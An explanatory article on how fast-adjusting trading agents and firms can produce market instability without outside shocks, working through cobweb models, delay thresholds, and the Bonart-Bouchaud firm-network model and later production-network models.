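# Can fast-adjusting AI trading agents cause market crises without an external shock?

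## What an unstable market is, and how speed comes into it

A market is in equilibrium when buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the current price, so nobody has a reason to change what they do. Real prices are rarely at equilibrium because weather, news and large orders push them away. In the textbook account, the reactions of buyers and sellers push prices back. But reactions that are too strong or too late can carry the price past equilibrium and further from it on the other side, so the market keeps swinging without another external shock. Economists call an equilibrium unstable when even a small disturbance makes the market move away from it.

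The question of whether software can destabilize a market by adjusting quickly comes from *Instabilities in large economies* (Bonart, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2014). The paper describes a model economy of interconnected firms that falls into crises almost without outside disturbance once the firms adjust production too fast. Real firms can only hire and build so quickly, but the speed at which a trading or pricing program adjusts is largely up to its designer, who may not know that a threshold exists.

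Ordinary investors can now use programs of this kind. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the US broker Robinhood was giving its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers instruct the agents in plain English and can set up "Loops", which are standing instructions such as checking the market every morning or looking for trades all night. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier tool for technical users, and by late September 2026 agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Market stability depends on how large the agents' trades are and how strongly the agents respond to price, and these figures don't measure either.

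### A market that overshoots

The simplest market that can become unstable is the cobweb market, which Nicholas Kaldor named in 1934 after the pattern that price and quantity trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price at harvest. Suppose they make a myopic forecast, meaning they expect this season's price to hold next season. After a poor harvest the price is high, so they all plant more. The price then drops, and they all plant less.

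The deviation is the distance of output from equilibrium, as a percentage of equilibrium output. If output is 10% too high, the price falls, and at that lower price farmers want to produce less than the equilibrium amount. The gain is the strength with which one deviation feeds back through the market into the next. With a gain of −k, a deviation of x makes farmers want a deviation of −kx. For example, k is 3 if a crop's price falls 3% for each extra 1% of output and farmers change their desired output by 1% for each 1% change in the price they expect. Output that is 10% too high then makes them want output that is 30% too low.

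Now let the farmers be cautious and close only a fraction γ of the gap between what they produce and what they would like to produce. The gap is −kx − x, or −(1 + k)x. Next season's deviation is therefore

x − γ(1 + k)x = [1 − γ(1 + k)] · x.

Each season multiplies the deviation by the number in square brackets. Deviations shrink if that number is between −1 and 1, but if it is below −1, each deviation is larger than the last and has the opposite sign. The stability threshold between these two cases is γ = 2/(1 + k), or 0.5 when k = 3. The table shows how an initial deviation of 10% changes for three values of γ.

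| Season | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 1 | +6.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 |
| 2 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +19.6 |
| 3 | +2.2 | −2.2 | −27.4 |
| 4 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +38.4 |
| 5 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −53.8 |

The first two columns shrink at the same rate, although one set of farmers adjusts four times as much per season as the other. Recovery is fastest between them, at γ = 1/(1 + k) = 0.25, where the multiplier is zero and the market returns to equilibrium after one season. Faster adjustment therefore helps only up to 0.25. Beyond that, the market overshoots equilibrium, and past 0.5 each overshoot is larger than the last. The farmers' forecasts and the demand for the crop are the same in the second and third columns.

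The threshold also depends on the gain, so speed is a danger only where the market's own reaction is already strong. If k is below 1, then 2/(1 + k) is above 1, and even farmers who jump straight to their desired output cannot destabilise the market.

The cobweb is a negative-feedback market, in which a higher expected price leads to a lower actual one. Markets for shares and houses can have positive feedback, because people who expect a higher price buy, and their buying raises the price. The same algebra, with a gain of +k, then gives a multiplier of 1 + γ(k − 1). When k is above 1, deviations grow for every γ greater than zero, so in this simple case adjusting more slowly slows the bubble but doesn't prevent it.

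Swings cannot keep growing forever, because output cannot fall below zero. *Inverse limits and statistical properties for chaotic implicitly defined economic models* (Mihailescu, 2011) discusses a cobweb market with the same partial adjustment but a curved demand schedule. Near equilibrium, its stability threshold is the same as the one above. Further out, the curve limits the size of the swings. With k = 3 and γ = 0.6, output ends up alternating between about 78% and 157% of its equilibrium level, and the price alternates between roughly twice and a quarter of its equilibrium level. These swings continue indefinitely without any shock to sustain them.

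Producers can also differ in how far they adjust. *Stability, Chaos and Multiple Attractors* (Onozaki, Sieg and Yokoo, 2006) starts from a cobweb market whose swings grow without limit when every supplier moves immediately to the output that would maximise profit at the current price. Adding a supplier who adjusts only part of the way kept the swings bounded, though they were irregular and chaotic. The swings became smaller as the number of such suppliers rose. A market's effective speed therefore depends on its mix of participants, and no single participant chooses it.

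An old objection to the cobweb model is that farmers are less foolish than it assumes. In 1935 Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler argued that pig farmers look at several years of prices. In a 1989 laboratory study, C. P. Wellford had people trade in a cobweb market where price swings should have kept growing. Prices instead moved towards equilibrium, though they varied more than in the stable version. The objection is a good one for people, who notice when they keep being wrong, but it applies to software only if the software can detect its own errors. A program with a fixed myopic forecast will repeat the same mistake until somebody rewrites it.

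### Step size, frequency and delay

So far, "fast" has meant a large γ, the share of the gap that an agent closes in one update. In everyday talk about automated trading, it usually means a short interval between updates, which has a different effect from a large γ.

Suppose producers revise output daily instead of once a season, still with k = 3, and close a tenth of the gap each day. If the price also responds every day, each update multiplies the deviation by 0.6, so an initial deviation of 10% shrinks to 0.06% after ten days. Frequent updating does no harm here because each correction is small and based on an up-to-date price.

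If the producers see a new price only every tenth day, they keep adjusting toward the same target, 30% below equilibrium, and close a tenth of the remaining gap each day. By the time the next price comes out, output has gone from 10% too high to 16% too low, and after ten more days it is about 26% too high. A γ of 0.1 is only a fifth of the threshold, but ten such steps on one price equal a single adjustment of 0.65, which exceeds the threshold.

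Agents that adjust all the time on old information follow a standard equation:

dx/dt = −c · x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the deviation x changes. On the right, c is the strength of the correction per unit of time, and τ is the delay. The market corrects now for the deviation it had τ ago. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the deviation behaves at different delays when c is 1. For other values of c, the same thresholds apply to the product cτ. When cτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the deviation can die away smoothly. When cτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the deviation overshoots and oscillates, but the oscillations fade. When cτ is above π/2, the oscillations grow.

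At the π/2 threshold, a full swing lasts exactly four delays, so every correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Each correction is therefore strongest as the market passes through equilibrium, when none is needed. This limit is slightly generous because it assumes that c and τ stay constant. When they vary over time, the guaranteed limit falls to 3/2 for a single delay and to 1 for several, according to the results reviewed in *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky, 2026). Delays in real markets do vary, and they tend to lengthen when trading is heaviest, so a designer would want to stay some way below the limit.

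Stability therefore depends on speed relative to delay. A program that corrects at a rate of 1 per second and receives the result after a tenth of a second has a cτ of 0.1, well below the threshold. An investor who corrects at a rate of 1 per day, using figures that are two days old, has a cτ of 2 and is past the threshold, despite correcting tens of thousands of times more slowly.

Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2015) find the same trade-off in a fuller version of the cobweb, in *Nonlinear Cobweb Model with Production Delays*. In their model, the price adjusts continuously to excess demand at a speed K, while supply responds to an earlier price. If supply reacts to price no more strongly than demand does, no delay can destabilise the market, just as the farmers could not destabilise theirs when k was below 1. If supply reacts more strongly, there is a critical delay, which is inversely proportional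 to K. In their numerical example, supply reacts twice as strongly as demand and K = 1, which gives a critical delay of about 1.21 time units. Doubling K would cut it to about 0.6. When the delay exceeds the critical value, the price settles into a regular cycle.

The c in the equation is the combined strength of correction across the whole market. Ten thousand agents that each sell a little when the price is high correct it as strongly as one agent selling ten thousand times as much. No agent can work out the total from its own settings, so it is hard to make an agent safe by adjusting it alone.

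### Setting the shocks to zero

A price chart doesn't show what caused a violent swing, but researchers can test for the cause in a model. They leave the agents as they are, give the market one small nudge, remove all outside shocks from then on, and see whether the swings persist.

If they do, the crisis is endogenous, meaning that the market's own dynamics produce it. The farmers with γ = 0.6 are an example. The nudge is needed because an unstable market that starts exactly at equilibrium will stay there, like a pencil balanced on its point.

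If the swings die out, what looked like a crisis may have been amplification, the enlargement of a shock from outside. A stable market can amplify shocks a great deal. Suppose a small random shock hits the cobweb every season. With k = 3 and γ = 0.4, output varies 1.25 times as much as the shocks do. At γ = 0.49 it varies 3.6 times as much, and at 0.499 about 11 times. All three markets are stable, so their swings die out once the shocks stop. In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, Bouchaud (2024) gives the general result that the size of the fluctuations and the time they take to fade both grow without limit as the pull back towards equilibrium weakens to nothing. A market just short of the threshold can therefore look very much like one just beyond it. Bouchaud names the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 among the cases in which a small disturbance threw a market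 into disorder, which would make it a case of amplification, at least to begin with.

A shared error is a separate problem that involves no overshooting. When many agents misjudge a price independently, their mistakes mostly cancel. Bonart and colleagues note that independent fluctuations average out in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so ten thousand agents, each typically wrong by 10%, would together be wrong by about 0.1%. If they all run the same model on the same data and make the same mistake, they are together wrong by 10%, however many there are. Slowing the agents down would only spread the error over a longer time.

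The zero-shock test does not catch this by itself, since a shared mistake can hold a price at the wrong level without making it swing. A second comparison can catch it, by replacing the shared mistake with independent mistakes of the same size and seeing whether the price still goes wrong. There is some reason to worry that language models make shared mistakes. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) had copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast prices in simulated markets and found less variety among them than among human participants. Those models are old now, but the Robinhood user in the demonstration that Roberts describes had only three models to choose from, and millions of customers relying on so few models could easily make correlated mistakes.

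One event can have more than one of these causes. The cobweb farmers, for example, all make the same naive forecast, and their market is unstable partly because nobody acts against that forecast. In real markets, the evidence for an endogenous crisis is always indirect, because nobody can remove the effect of news.

### Kinds of software agent

Programs that trade or set prices differ in what determines their speed. The simplest follow a fixed rule, such as "raise the fee by a set percentage when demand is above target", and anyone who can read the rule can work out γ. Gradient learners adjust a price or quantity in whatever direction would have raised their profit, by an amount proportional to a step size, η, chosen by their designer. Reinforcement learners try out actions, keep running estimates of each one's payoff and gradually favour the best. Their learning rate resembles η, but it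 controls how fast the estimates change and may affect the price only indirectly. They also explore by acting partly at random. This randomness comes from inside the market, but a stable market will amplify it just as it amplifies news, so a careful zero-shock test has to reduce it too.

The speed is hardest to find in language-model agents. Such an agent receives market data and instructions as text and returns a forecast, a price or an order, and its code doesn't specify γ. Robinhood's customers decide how often a Loop runs, which fixes the update interval, and can cap how much the agent trades at a time, which limits the step. Within that limit, how much of a gap the agent closes depends on how the model responds to the prompt and the prices, and the only way to find out is to watch it trade.

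## The firm-network model: crises when production adjusts too fast

Bonart, Bouchaud, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar built their model to answer an older question about business cycles. The parameter γ specifies how fast firms adjust, so their speed doesn't have to be inferred from their behavior.

### Small shocks, large cycles

Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, puts growth in US output since 1950 at about 3% a year, give or take 2.5%. Economists still disagree about what causes these fluctuations, which are nearly as large as the growth itself. Independent shocks to individual firms mostly average out, so they should leave total output almost unchanged. In the 1990s, Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist named this mismatch the "small shocks, large business cycles" puzzle.

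*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual explanations for excess volatility. Some economists look for shocks that hit every firm at once, but the ones they can identify often seem too small to explain it. Xavier Gabaix proposed in 2011 that some firms are so large that their individual shocks don't average out across the economy. Others study how shocks spread along supply chains from firms to their customers.

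The evidence doesn't clearly favour firm-level shocks. Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2008), in *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, found that shocks common to all sectors were still the main source of variation in US industrial production, though the share due to sector-specific shocks more than doubled after the mid-1980s, to 30%. But their method assumes that the economy is always in equilibrium. If sectors swung together for internal reasons, the method would probably count the swing as a common shock, because it has no other category for it.

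All these answers start with shocks and ask how they come to matter so much. In the 2014 model the shocks hardly matter.

### An economy of firms that supply each other

The model has n firms, each making one good, and a single household that represents all consumers. The household works for the firms and buys their goods. The firms also buy from one another, as a bakery buys flour and a mill buys electricity, and these purchases form the network.

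Two numbers describe production. The labour share, a, is the weight of labour among a firm's inputs, and purchased goods make up the rest. The returns to scale, b, determine how much output rises when a firm increases all its inputs together. With b = 0.9, a firm that doubles its inputs gets only 87% more output, because 2 to the power 0.9 is 1.87. b must be below 1 for a firm to have a most profitable size. If b were exactly 1, a profitable firm could always double its profit by doubling its size.

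Firms can also partly replace one input with another, according to a standard formula called Cobb-Douglas. With this formula, an equilibrium exists for any network, so if the economy fails to settle, the lack of an equilibrium can't be the reason.

Each period runs as follows:

1. The goods that firms planned in the last period come to market, and prices move until the household and the other firms have bought all of them. Economists call this market clearing.
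2. Each firm forecasts the next price of its good by taking the current price and adding q times the latest change. With q = 0 it expects the price to stay put. With q = 1 it expects a 2% rise to be followed by another 2% rise, and with a negative q it expects part or all of the rise to reverse.
3. The firm works out x\*(t+1), the output that would earn the most profit if the forecast came true.
4. It moves only part of the way there, to x(t+1) = (1 − γ)x(t) + γx\*(t+1), and buys the labour and goods that this plan requires.

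x(t) is the firm's output in period t or, for small deviations, its percentage distance from equilibrium. The purchases in step 4 are part of the demand in step 1, so firms' plans for the next period affect this period's prices. The model's shocks are small random variations in each firm's productivity.

Bonart and colleagues add only two imperfections to the textbook economy, the myopic forecast and the partial adjustment. The textbook equilibrium remains a solution, and they ask whether an economy that starts slightly away from it returns.

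### Where the threshold comes from

For small deviations, the effects of different firms add together, so any pattern of deviations can be split into modes. A mode is a pattern across firms that keeps its shape from one period to the next while it grows, shrinks or oscillates. The economy is unstable if any mode grows. Modes differ in a number s, which reflects how strongly each pattern passes along the supply links. In the simplest mode, s = 0, nothing passes along the links, and a firm's deviation affects that firm again only through the price of its own good.

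The figures in the rest of this passage are calculated from the model's equations for that simplest mode. Suppose b = 0.9, q = 0, and a firm produces 1% too much. Its customers spend the same amount of money as before, so the price falls by 1%. A firm produces up to the point where the last unit costs as much as it sells for, so it now wants to bring that cost down by 1%. Producing 1% more takes about 1.11% more inputs (1/0.9 = 1.11), so the cost of the last unit rises by about 0.11% for each extra 1% of output. To lower that cost by 1%, the firm has to cut output by 9%.

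This is the cobweb market again, with k = b/(1 − b) = 9. Because 1 + k equals 1/(1 − b), each period multiplies a deviation by

1 − γ/(1 − b),

and the stability threshold is

γ = 2(1 − b),

or 0.2 when b = 0.9. Firms that close a tenth of the gap each period get back to equilibrium in one step. Firms that close a quarter of it, which still sounds cautious, turn a surplus of 1% into a shortage of 1.5%.

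The risk of instability depends mostly on b. When b = 0.5, the threshold is 1, so firms can close almost the whole gap at once without making deviations grow. The threshold falls to 0.4 at b = 0.8, 0.1 at b = 0.95 and 0.02 at b = 0.99. As b approaches 1, the cost of the last unit hardly changes with output, so a tiny change in price calls for an enormous change in production, and only very slow adjustment keeps deviations from growing.

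The forecast rule shifts the threshold too. With q included, the simplest mode follows

x(t+1) = (1 − γ)x(t) − γk[x(t) + q(x(t) − x(t−1))].

At the threshold, a deviation changes sign every period and keeps its size. Setting x(t) = 1 and x(t+1) = x(t−1) = −1 and solving for γ gives

γ = 2(1 − b)/(1 + 2bq),

which approaches 2(1 − b)/(1 + 2q) when b is close to 1. With b = 0.9 and q = 1, the threshold is 0.2/2.8, or about 0.07. If q is below about −0.28, a slower oscillation that takes several periods to turn round is the first to grow, and the threshold becomes (1 − b)/(b|q|).

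| q | What a firm expects after a 2% price rise | Threshold for γ (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A further rise of 2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | A further rise of 1% | 0.11 |
| 0 | No change | 0.20 |
| −0.25 | A fall of 0.5% | 0.36 |
| −0.5 | A fall of 1% | 0.22 |
| −1 | A fall of 2% | 0.11 |

Firms that extrapolate are dangerous because they treat the price rise caused by a shortage as the start of a trend and expand even more. Expecting a mild reversal helps, since prices in an overshooting market do tend to reverse, but the benefit soon runs out as the expected reversal grows. A firm with q = −1 expects the price to return fully to its level one period earlier, so it is in effect planning on an old price. This acts like a delay and halves the threshold compared with q = 0.

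### What the simulated economy does

The linear calculation shows when small deviations grow, but not where they end up. To find out, Bonart and colleagues simulated 64 firms with q = −1 and productivity shocks of 0.1%. The simulated economy was stable up to a γ of about 0.115, close to the 0.11 that the simplest mode gives at b = 0.9.

Somewhat above the threshold, at γ = 0.13, total output went through cycles of about 50 steps. The simplest mode alone would complete a cycle every five or six steps, so the longer cycle must come from something the one-mode calculation leaves out, such as the firms' effects on one another or the limits on large swings. At γ = 0.185 the economy was chaotic, with output swinging irregularly and never settling into a repeating cycle, even though the firms' rules contain no randomness.

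These swings arise from the model's own dynamics rather than from amplified shocks. In the turbulent phase, their size didn't depend on the size of the shocks, and output stayed volatile even as the shocks went to zero.

The volatility also survived as the number of firms grew, which independent fluctuations could not do. The reason is that the firms had begun to move together. Below the threshold, the average correlation between sectors was a few percent, and in the turbulent phase it rose to more than 50%. If n equal firms each fluctuate by an amount σ, and ρ is the average correlation between them, their average fluctuates by

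σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With no correlation, the average of 64 firms fluctuates an eighth as much as a single firm, and the average of 6,400 firms an eightieth as much. With a correlation of 0.5, the average fluctuates 71% as much as a single firm, whether there are 64 firms or 6,400. No common shock or shared news synchronised the firms, but they all used the same forecast rule and the same γ. A more varied population might have been less synchronised.

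Real industries are less synchronised than those in the model's turbulent phase. In a 2011 presentation of their work on US industrial production, Foerster and colleagues reported that the average correlation between sectors' growth rates from 1972 to 2007 was 0.19 for quarterly data and 0.08 for monthly data. The quarterly figure was 0.27 before 1984 and 0.11 afterwards. The comparison is loose because a step in the model has no fixed length and growth rates differ from output levels. But the model's turbulent phase produces correlations above 50%, so much higher that the US economy can hardly have spent those decades deep in that phase. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether it was near the threshold, where a stable economy amplifies its shocks, or was stable and subject to common shocks.

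In the simulations, total output was higher in the turbulent phase, but the household consumed less. This is possible because total output includes the goods that firms use up in making other goods. Total output alone was therefore a misleading measure of how well this economy was doing.

### Why the shape of the network matters little

In equilibrium models, the pattern of supply links matters a good deal for how much shocks are amplified. Bouchaud notes that firm-level shocks average out in these models unless the network is very unbalanced, with a few hub firms supplying a large part of the economy.

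The network's shape matters much less in the 2014 model because the household links all the firms, even if the supply links between them are removed. The household earns income from every firm and spends it on every firm's goods. If a shipyard expands and pays more in wages, its workers have more to spend at the bakery, so the bakery's price changes even though it has never sold anything to the shipyard.

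The simplest mode supports the same conclusion. Its threshold depends on b and q but not on who supplies whom, since each firm overshoots the demand for the good it produces. A complicated web of dependencies may change how a crisis spreads, but this kind of instability can occur without one.

### Why accurate forecasts are not enough

Perhaps only the firms' short-sighted forecasts cause the crises, and not the speed at which they adjust production. A well-known model economy, which Bonart and colleagues use as their benchmark, seems to support this explanation.

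Long and Plosser (1983), in *Real Business Cycles*, describe an economy in which, as in the firm-network model, sectors buy each other's goods and production takes one period. Firms adjust completely, as if γ were 1, and the economy is stable. A shock to one sector spreads because a shortage of its product limits what its customers can make in the next period, but the effect fades without overshooting. If purchased goods have a combined weight of 0.45 in production and every firm makes 10% too little in one period, output is 4.5% too low in the next period and 2% too low in the one after. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi took this model as the starting point for their 2019 primer on production networks.

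By contrast, the simplest mode of the 2014 model multiplies every deviation by −9 when b = 0.9, q = 0 and γ = 1. The two models behave differently because their agents form expectations differently. The agents in Long and Plosser's economy know how it works and take the whole future into account.

In a plain cobweb market, accurate forecasts would solve the problem. Farmers who foresee next season's price correctly know that it will be low if they all plant too much. With k = 9, the deviation x they choose must satisfy x = −9x, so x is zero. The market goes straight to equilibrium, however fast the farmers adjust.

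The network economy is harder because a good's price today depends on how much of it other firms buy for tomorrow's production. Their purchases depend on the price they expect for their own goods tomorrow, which in turn depends on purchases for the day after. Many paths for prices and output can satisfy these conditions with every forecast coming true, and most lead away from equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, that a share pays a dividend of 5 a year and investors require a return of 5%. Its equilibrium price is 100. If the price is 101 instead, investors need a return of 5.05. The dividend supplies 5, so they will hold the share only if they expect the price to rise to 101.05. If it does, the next price has to be about 101.10 to satisfy them again. The excess over 100 grows by 5% a year, which brings the price to about 111 after 50 years and to more than 230 after a century. Investors'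 forecasts are correct every year, but the price keeps moving further from 100 unless it starts at exactly 100.

Economists exclude the runaway paths with a transversality condition, which Bouchaud describes as a "no-explosion" condition at infinity. This makes sense for a single planner who thinks through the entire future and sees that an exploding path would be wasteful or impossible, but a large number of separate firms have no such planner. As Bonart and colleagues argue, unbiased forecasts are therefore not sufficient at γ = 1. Rational firms must also coordinate on the one stable path, and each must count on the others to do so. A firm that is always right about the next period could still be on a runaway path without knowing it. Bouchaud makes a similar complaint about some recent models in which markets don't clear, because these models also require agents to coordinate from the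 outset on a single forward-looking path.

Because the firms in this model are myopic, slow adjustment keeps the economy stable, and removing it without also removing the myopia makes matters worse. Economics textbooks usually treat slow adjustment as a friction that keeps the economy from reaching its best state.

Defenders of rational expectations reply that people learn. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja have argued that rational expectations can emerge in the long run if the environment stays stationary for long enough. Bouchaud answers that nobody has shown how long this takes, and that technology, policy and institutions may change first. Another reply is that a runaway path must eventually hit some physical limit, so clever agents would foresee the end and not start down it. That works if they look far enough ahead, but in the share example the price is still only about 11% too high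 after half a century.

Coordination doesn't guarantee a stable economy either. Jess Benhabib and Kazuo Nishimura showed in 1979 that standard growth models with linked sectors can cycle endlessly without any outside shock, and that such cycles can be optimal, as Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi note. Myopia is therefore only one possible cause of endogenous swings. The 2014 model adds a role for the speed of adjustment, which determines whether myopic firms produce these swings.

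### How far to trust the threshold

Nobody has calibrated the 2014 model to a real economy, and its threshold of 0.115 has no practical meaning until somebody specifies whether a time step is a week or a year. Bouchaud accepts this limitation for the whole family of models, calling them toy models and saying that there is "no smoking gun" in the data, but defends them as a necessary early stage in which researchers find out what can happen before they check what does. That seems a fair defence of the mechanism, though it doesn't support any of the specific numbers.

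The gain of 9 is more doubtful than the missing calendar. It depends on assuming that firms have nearly constant returns to scale and take the price as given. A firm that is the only maker of its good would soon notice that the price drops when it expands, and would hold back. Price-taking makes more sense if each "firm" stands for a sector of small competitors, none of which can move the price. Even then, few managers would plan to cut output by 9% because a price had fallen by 1%. If the true response were 2% instead of 9%, the threshold would be 2/3 instead of 0.2.

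The firms also never revise their forecast rule. This may not matter much in the chaotic phase, since irregular swings are hard to predict. It matters more for the regular cycle at γ = 0.13, which repeats about every 50 steps. A firm with good records could find this pattern and exploit it by producing more when its competitors produce less, which would tend to flatten the cycle.

The model also assumes market clearing, meaning that prices adjust at once so that firms sell everything they make, whereas a real firm can store unsold goods. Bouchaud himself later helped to criticize this assumption. In *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Excess Volatility in Firm Networks*, Dessertaine, Moran and colleagues (2020), including Bouchaud, write that the 2014 model imposed market clearing "by fiat" and that this led to conceptual inconsistencies and even to "spurious instabilities". Some of the instability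 may therefore come from the model and not from the economy it describes. The main finding did survive, since firms that over-react also produce swings in the more careful 2020 model.

*Price dynamics, financial fragility and aggregate volatility*, by Mandel, Landini and colleagues, provides some independent support for the split between regimes, but not for the role of γ. In its model, firms and households set prices adaptively and face financial limits. The economy also settles into either an equilibrium regime or a disequilibrium regime with financial fragility and volatile output, depending on how tight those limits are.

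A recent result seems to point the other way. Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, studied a network economy in which new shocks arrive before firms have finished adjusting to the old ones. The effects of successive shocks partly cancel, and slower adjustment makes growth less volatile. On a reconstructed network of US firms, volatility was about a tenth of what it would have been if the economy had reached equilibrium after every shock. They attribute the contrast with Bonart and colleagues and others partly to markets that don't clear and inventories that pile up in those models. That can't explain the contrast with the 2014 model, because its markets clear.

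Their other explanation is more useful. They measure the volatility of growth rates, whereas the earlier papers measure the volatility of output levels, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose that in a single market, each period's deviation is φ times the previous one plus a new shock with standard deviation 1. The level then has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − φ²), and the change from one period to the next has a standard deviation of √(2/(1 + φ)).

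| φ | Behaviour | Variation in level | Variation in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Slow return | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | Immediate return | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| −0.9 | Overshooting | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Moving from an immediate return to a slow one makes levels more volatile and growth less so, as Mandel and Veetil find. Moving to overshooting instead makes both more volatile. Mandel and Veetil's economy doesn't reach the bottom row, probably because its firms spend the money they have on inputs and don't aim for a profit-maximising target. A small change in price therefore never leads them to make a ninefold change in output. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that how strongly firms respond matters at least as much as how fast.

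The last simplification is that all firms revise their plans in the same step. For the simplest mode, staggering the revisions would change nothing if each firm were the only maker of its good, because each overshoots in its own market whatever the others do. Staggering does help if each "firm" is a sector of many small producers. If a random half of them revise in any given step, the sector closes only half as much of the gap, and the threshold for each producer's γ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If they all revise in the same step, the threshold returns to 0.2, even if no producer has become faster.

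## Later production models: which kind of speed matters

In the 2014 model, prices adjust instantly, so only production can adjust too fast. When goods can stay unsold, prices adjust at a separate speed, and fast price adjustment does not necessarily cause the same damage as fast production adjustment.

### Too slow, workable and too fast

Dessertaine and colleagues dropped the assumption that markets clear. In each period of their model, a firm plans its output expecting the same demand as last time, and orders the labour and inputs it needs. If customers want less than the firm has, the rest goes into storage, where some of it spoils. If they want more, each customer gets the same fraction of its order. Inputs cannot replace one another, so a bakery that runs out of flour cannot use extra electricity instead.

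Firms react to surplus goods and to profits. In the main simulations a single number, α, sets the strength of every reaction:

change in price = −α × surplus − α × profit

change in planned output = −α × surplus + α × profit

All of these are percentages. With α = 0.4, a firm with a 10% surplus and no profit cuts both its price and its planned output by about 4%. A profitable firm expands, but its price falls because competitors undercut it. Wages fall when there is unemployment, and a separate parameter, ω, sets how strongly.

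The simulations started 100 firms up to 0.1% away from equilibrium and ran for 20,000 periods without any further shock. The table shows the outcomes for an economy of moderate productivity with ω = 0.1, assuming that a period is a quarter of a year and that half of all stored goods spoil each quarter. The middle column shows the share of an imbalance that a firm tries to remove in one quarter.

| α | Share removed per quarter | Outcome |
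|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Under 10% | Collapse of production |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 10% to 33% | Lasting unemployment, falling wages and prices |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 33% to 42% | Equilibrium |
| Above 0.55 | Over 42% | Cycles or chaos |

The table's results for fast-adjusting firms match the 2014 result, but here firms can also adjust too slowly. If all firms react with the same strength, the economy collapses when α is below ω, whatever the supply network looks like. This is probably because wages then fall faster than prices, so workers can afford less and less of what the firms make, and each round of cuts leads to another.

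In the second row of the table, firms keep expecting more profit than they get. Dessertaine and colleagues doubt that real firms would tolerate this for long. They suggest firms would learn to react more strongly, which could bring the economy to equilibrium or carry it past equilibrium into cycles. With a workable range as narrow as 33% to 42%, overshooting seems easy.

Near the boundary between equilibrium and cycles, the model also produces intermittent crises without any external shock. The economy quickly settles and looks calm, then prices surge and production plummets, and then calm returns and the sequence repeats. This is probably because the economy follows different rules in surplus and in shortage, since nobody can buy goods that don't exist. Suppose that deviations shrink by 10% in each period of surplus and grow by 30% in each period of shortage. A deviation falls to about 95%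 of its original size after three periods of surplus and one of shortage, but rises to about 105% after two of surplus and one of shortage. Anyone who tested this market only during surpluses would conclude that it was stable.

### Why spoilage and diminishing returns help

Equilibrium is easier to reach when goods spoil quickly. When goods last, a firm with a full storeroom stops ordering, so its suppliers cut production. Once the storeroom is empty, the firm orders again, and the suppliers expand just as every other customer is restocking. Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect. It can't happen when goods spoil immediately, because firms have to buy inputs as they need them. Other crises are still possible, and Dessertaine and colleagues illustrate intermittent ones in an economy whose goods all spoil immediately.

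In the economy in the table, no speed leads to equilibrium if goods lose less than about 25% of their stock every three months. Most manufactured goods keep far better than that, so the model, taken literally, predicts permanent cycles for them. This is hard to believe, and it probably results from the firms' crude stock management. They use up whatever they have before ordering more, while a real purchasing manager would smooth the orders.

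Diminishing returns also help. With constant returns, a firm's cost per unit doesn't depend on how much it makes, so overproduction doesn't directly change its profit margin. With diminishing returns, making 10% more raises the unit cost by 0.5% if b, the returns to scale, is 0.95, and by 2.4% if b is 0.8. The shrinking margin gives the firm a reason to stop expanding. Diminishing returns raised the highest safe speed in the 2014 model, while in the later paper's calculations they lower the minimum speed that firms need to reach equilibrium.

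### Fast prices and fast quantities

These simulations can't show whether fast price adjustment or fast production adjustment causes the damage, because prices and production react with the same strength. Gualdi and Mandel (2018) varied two speeds separately in *On the Emergence of Scale-free Production Networks*. The first is the share of the gap between its current price and the market-clearing price that a firm closes each period. The second is how quickly firms shift their spending towards the cheapest mix of inputs.

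With 2,000 firms and both speeds at 0.5, the economy converged to equilibrium. When the price speed was only 0.05, all firms went through booms and slumps together. Production first exceeded demand and unsold stock piled up, so prices fell. Demand then overtook production, but prices kept falling because firms still had old stock to sell. By the time the stock ran out, prices were far too low, and they rose sharply until the next surplus began to build.

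With both speeds at 0.9, shortages and rationing persisted. Inputs in this simulation were close substitutes, so a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cut its relative orders by about 5%. Firms this responsive to price probably crowd into whichever supplier was cheap a moment ago. The problem disappeared when the response was below about 2.25%, so fast purchasing was dangerous only where buyers also responded strongly to price.

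Gualdi and Mandel draw two conclusions that seem to conflict. The economy is more stable when prices move fast relative to purchasing, yet the range of stable settings grows as prices slow down in absolute terms. The cobweb farmers can help to explain this. Let the price close only a fraction τ of the gap to its market-clearing level each season, and suppose that unsold crops rot. The threshold for the farmers' adjustment fraction is then

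γ = 2(2 − τ)/(2 − τ + kτ).

With k = 3, the threshold is 0.5 when τ = 1, as before, but it rises to 0.71 when τ = 0.75 and to 1 when τ = 0.5. When the price adjusts slowly, it reflects only part of each surplus, so the farmers overreact less. Slow price adjustment becomes harmful once the crop can be stored, because the stored surplus keeps pushing the price down after the farmers have cut back.

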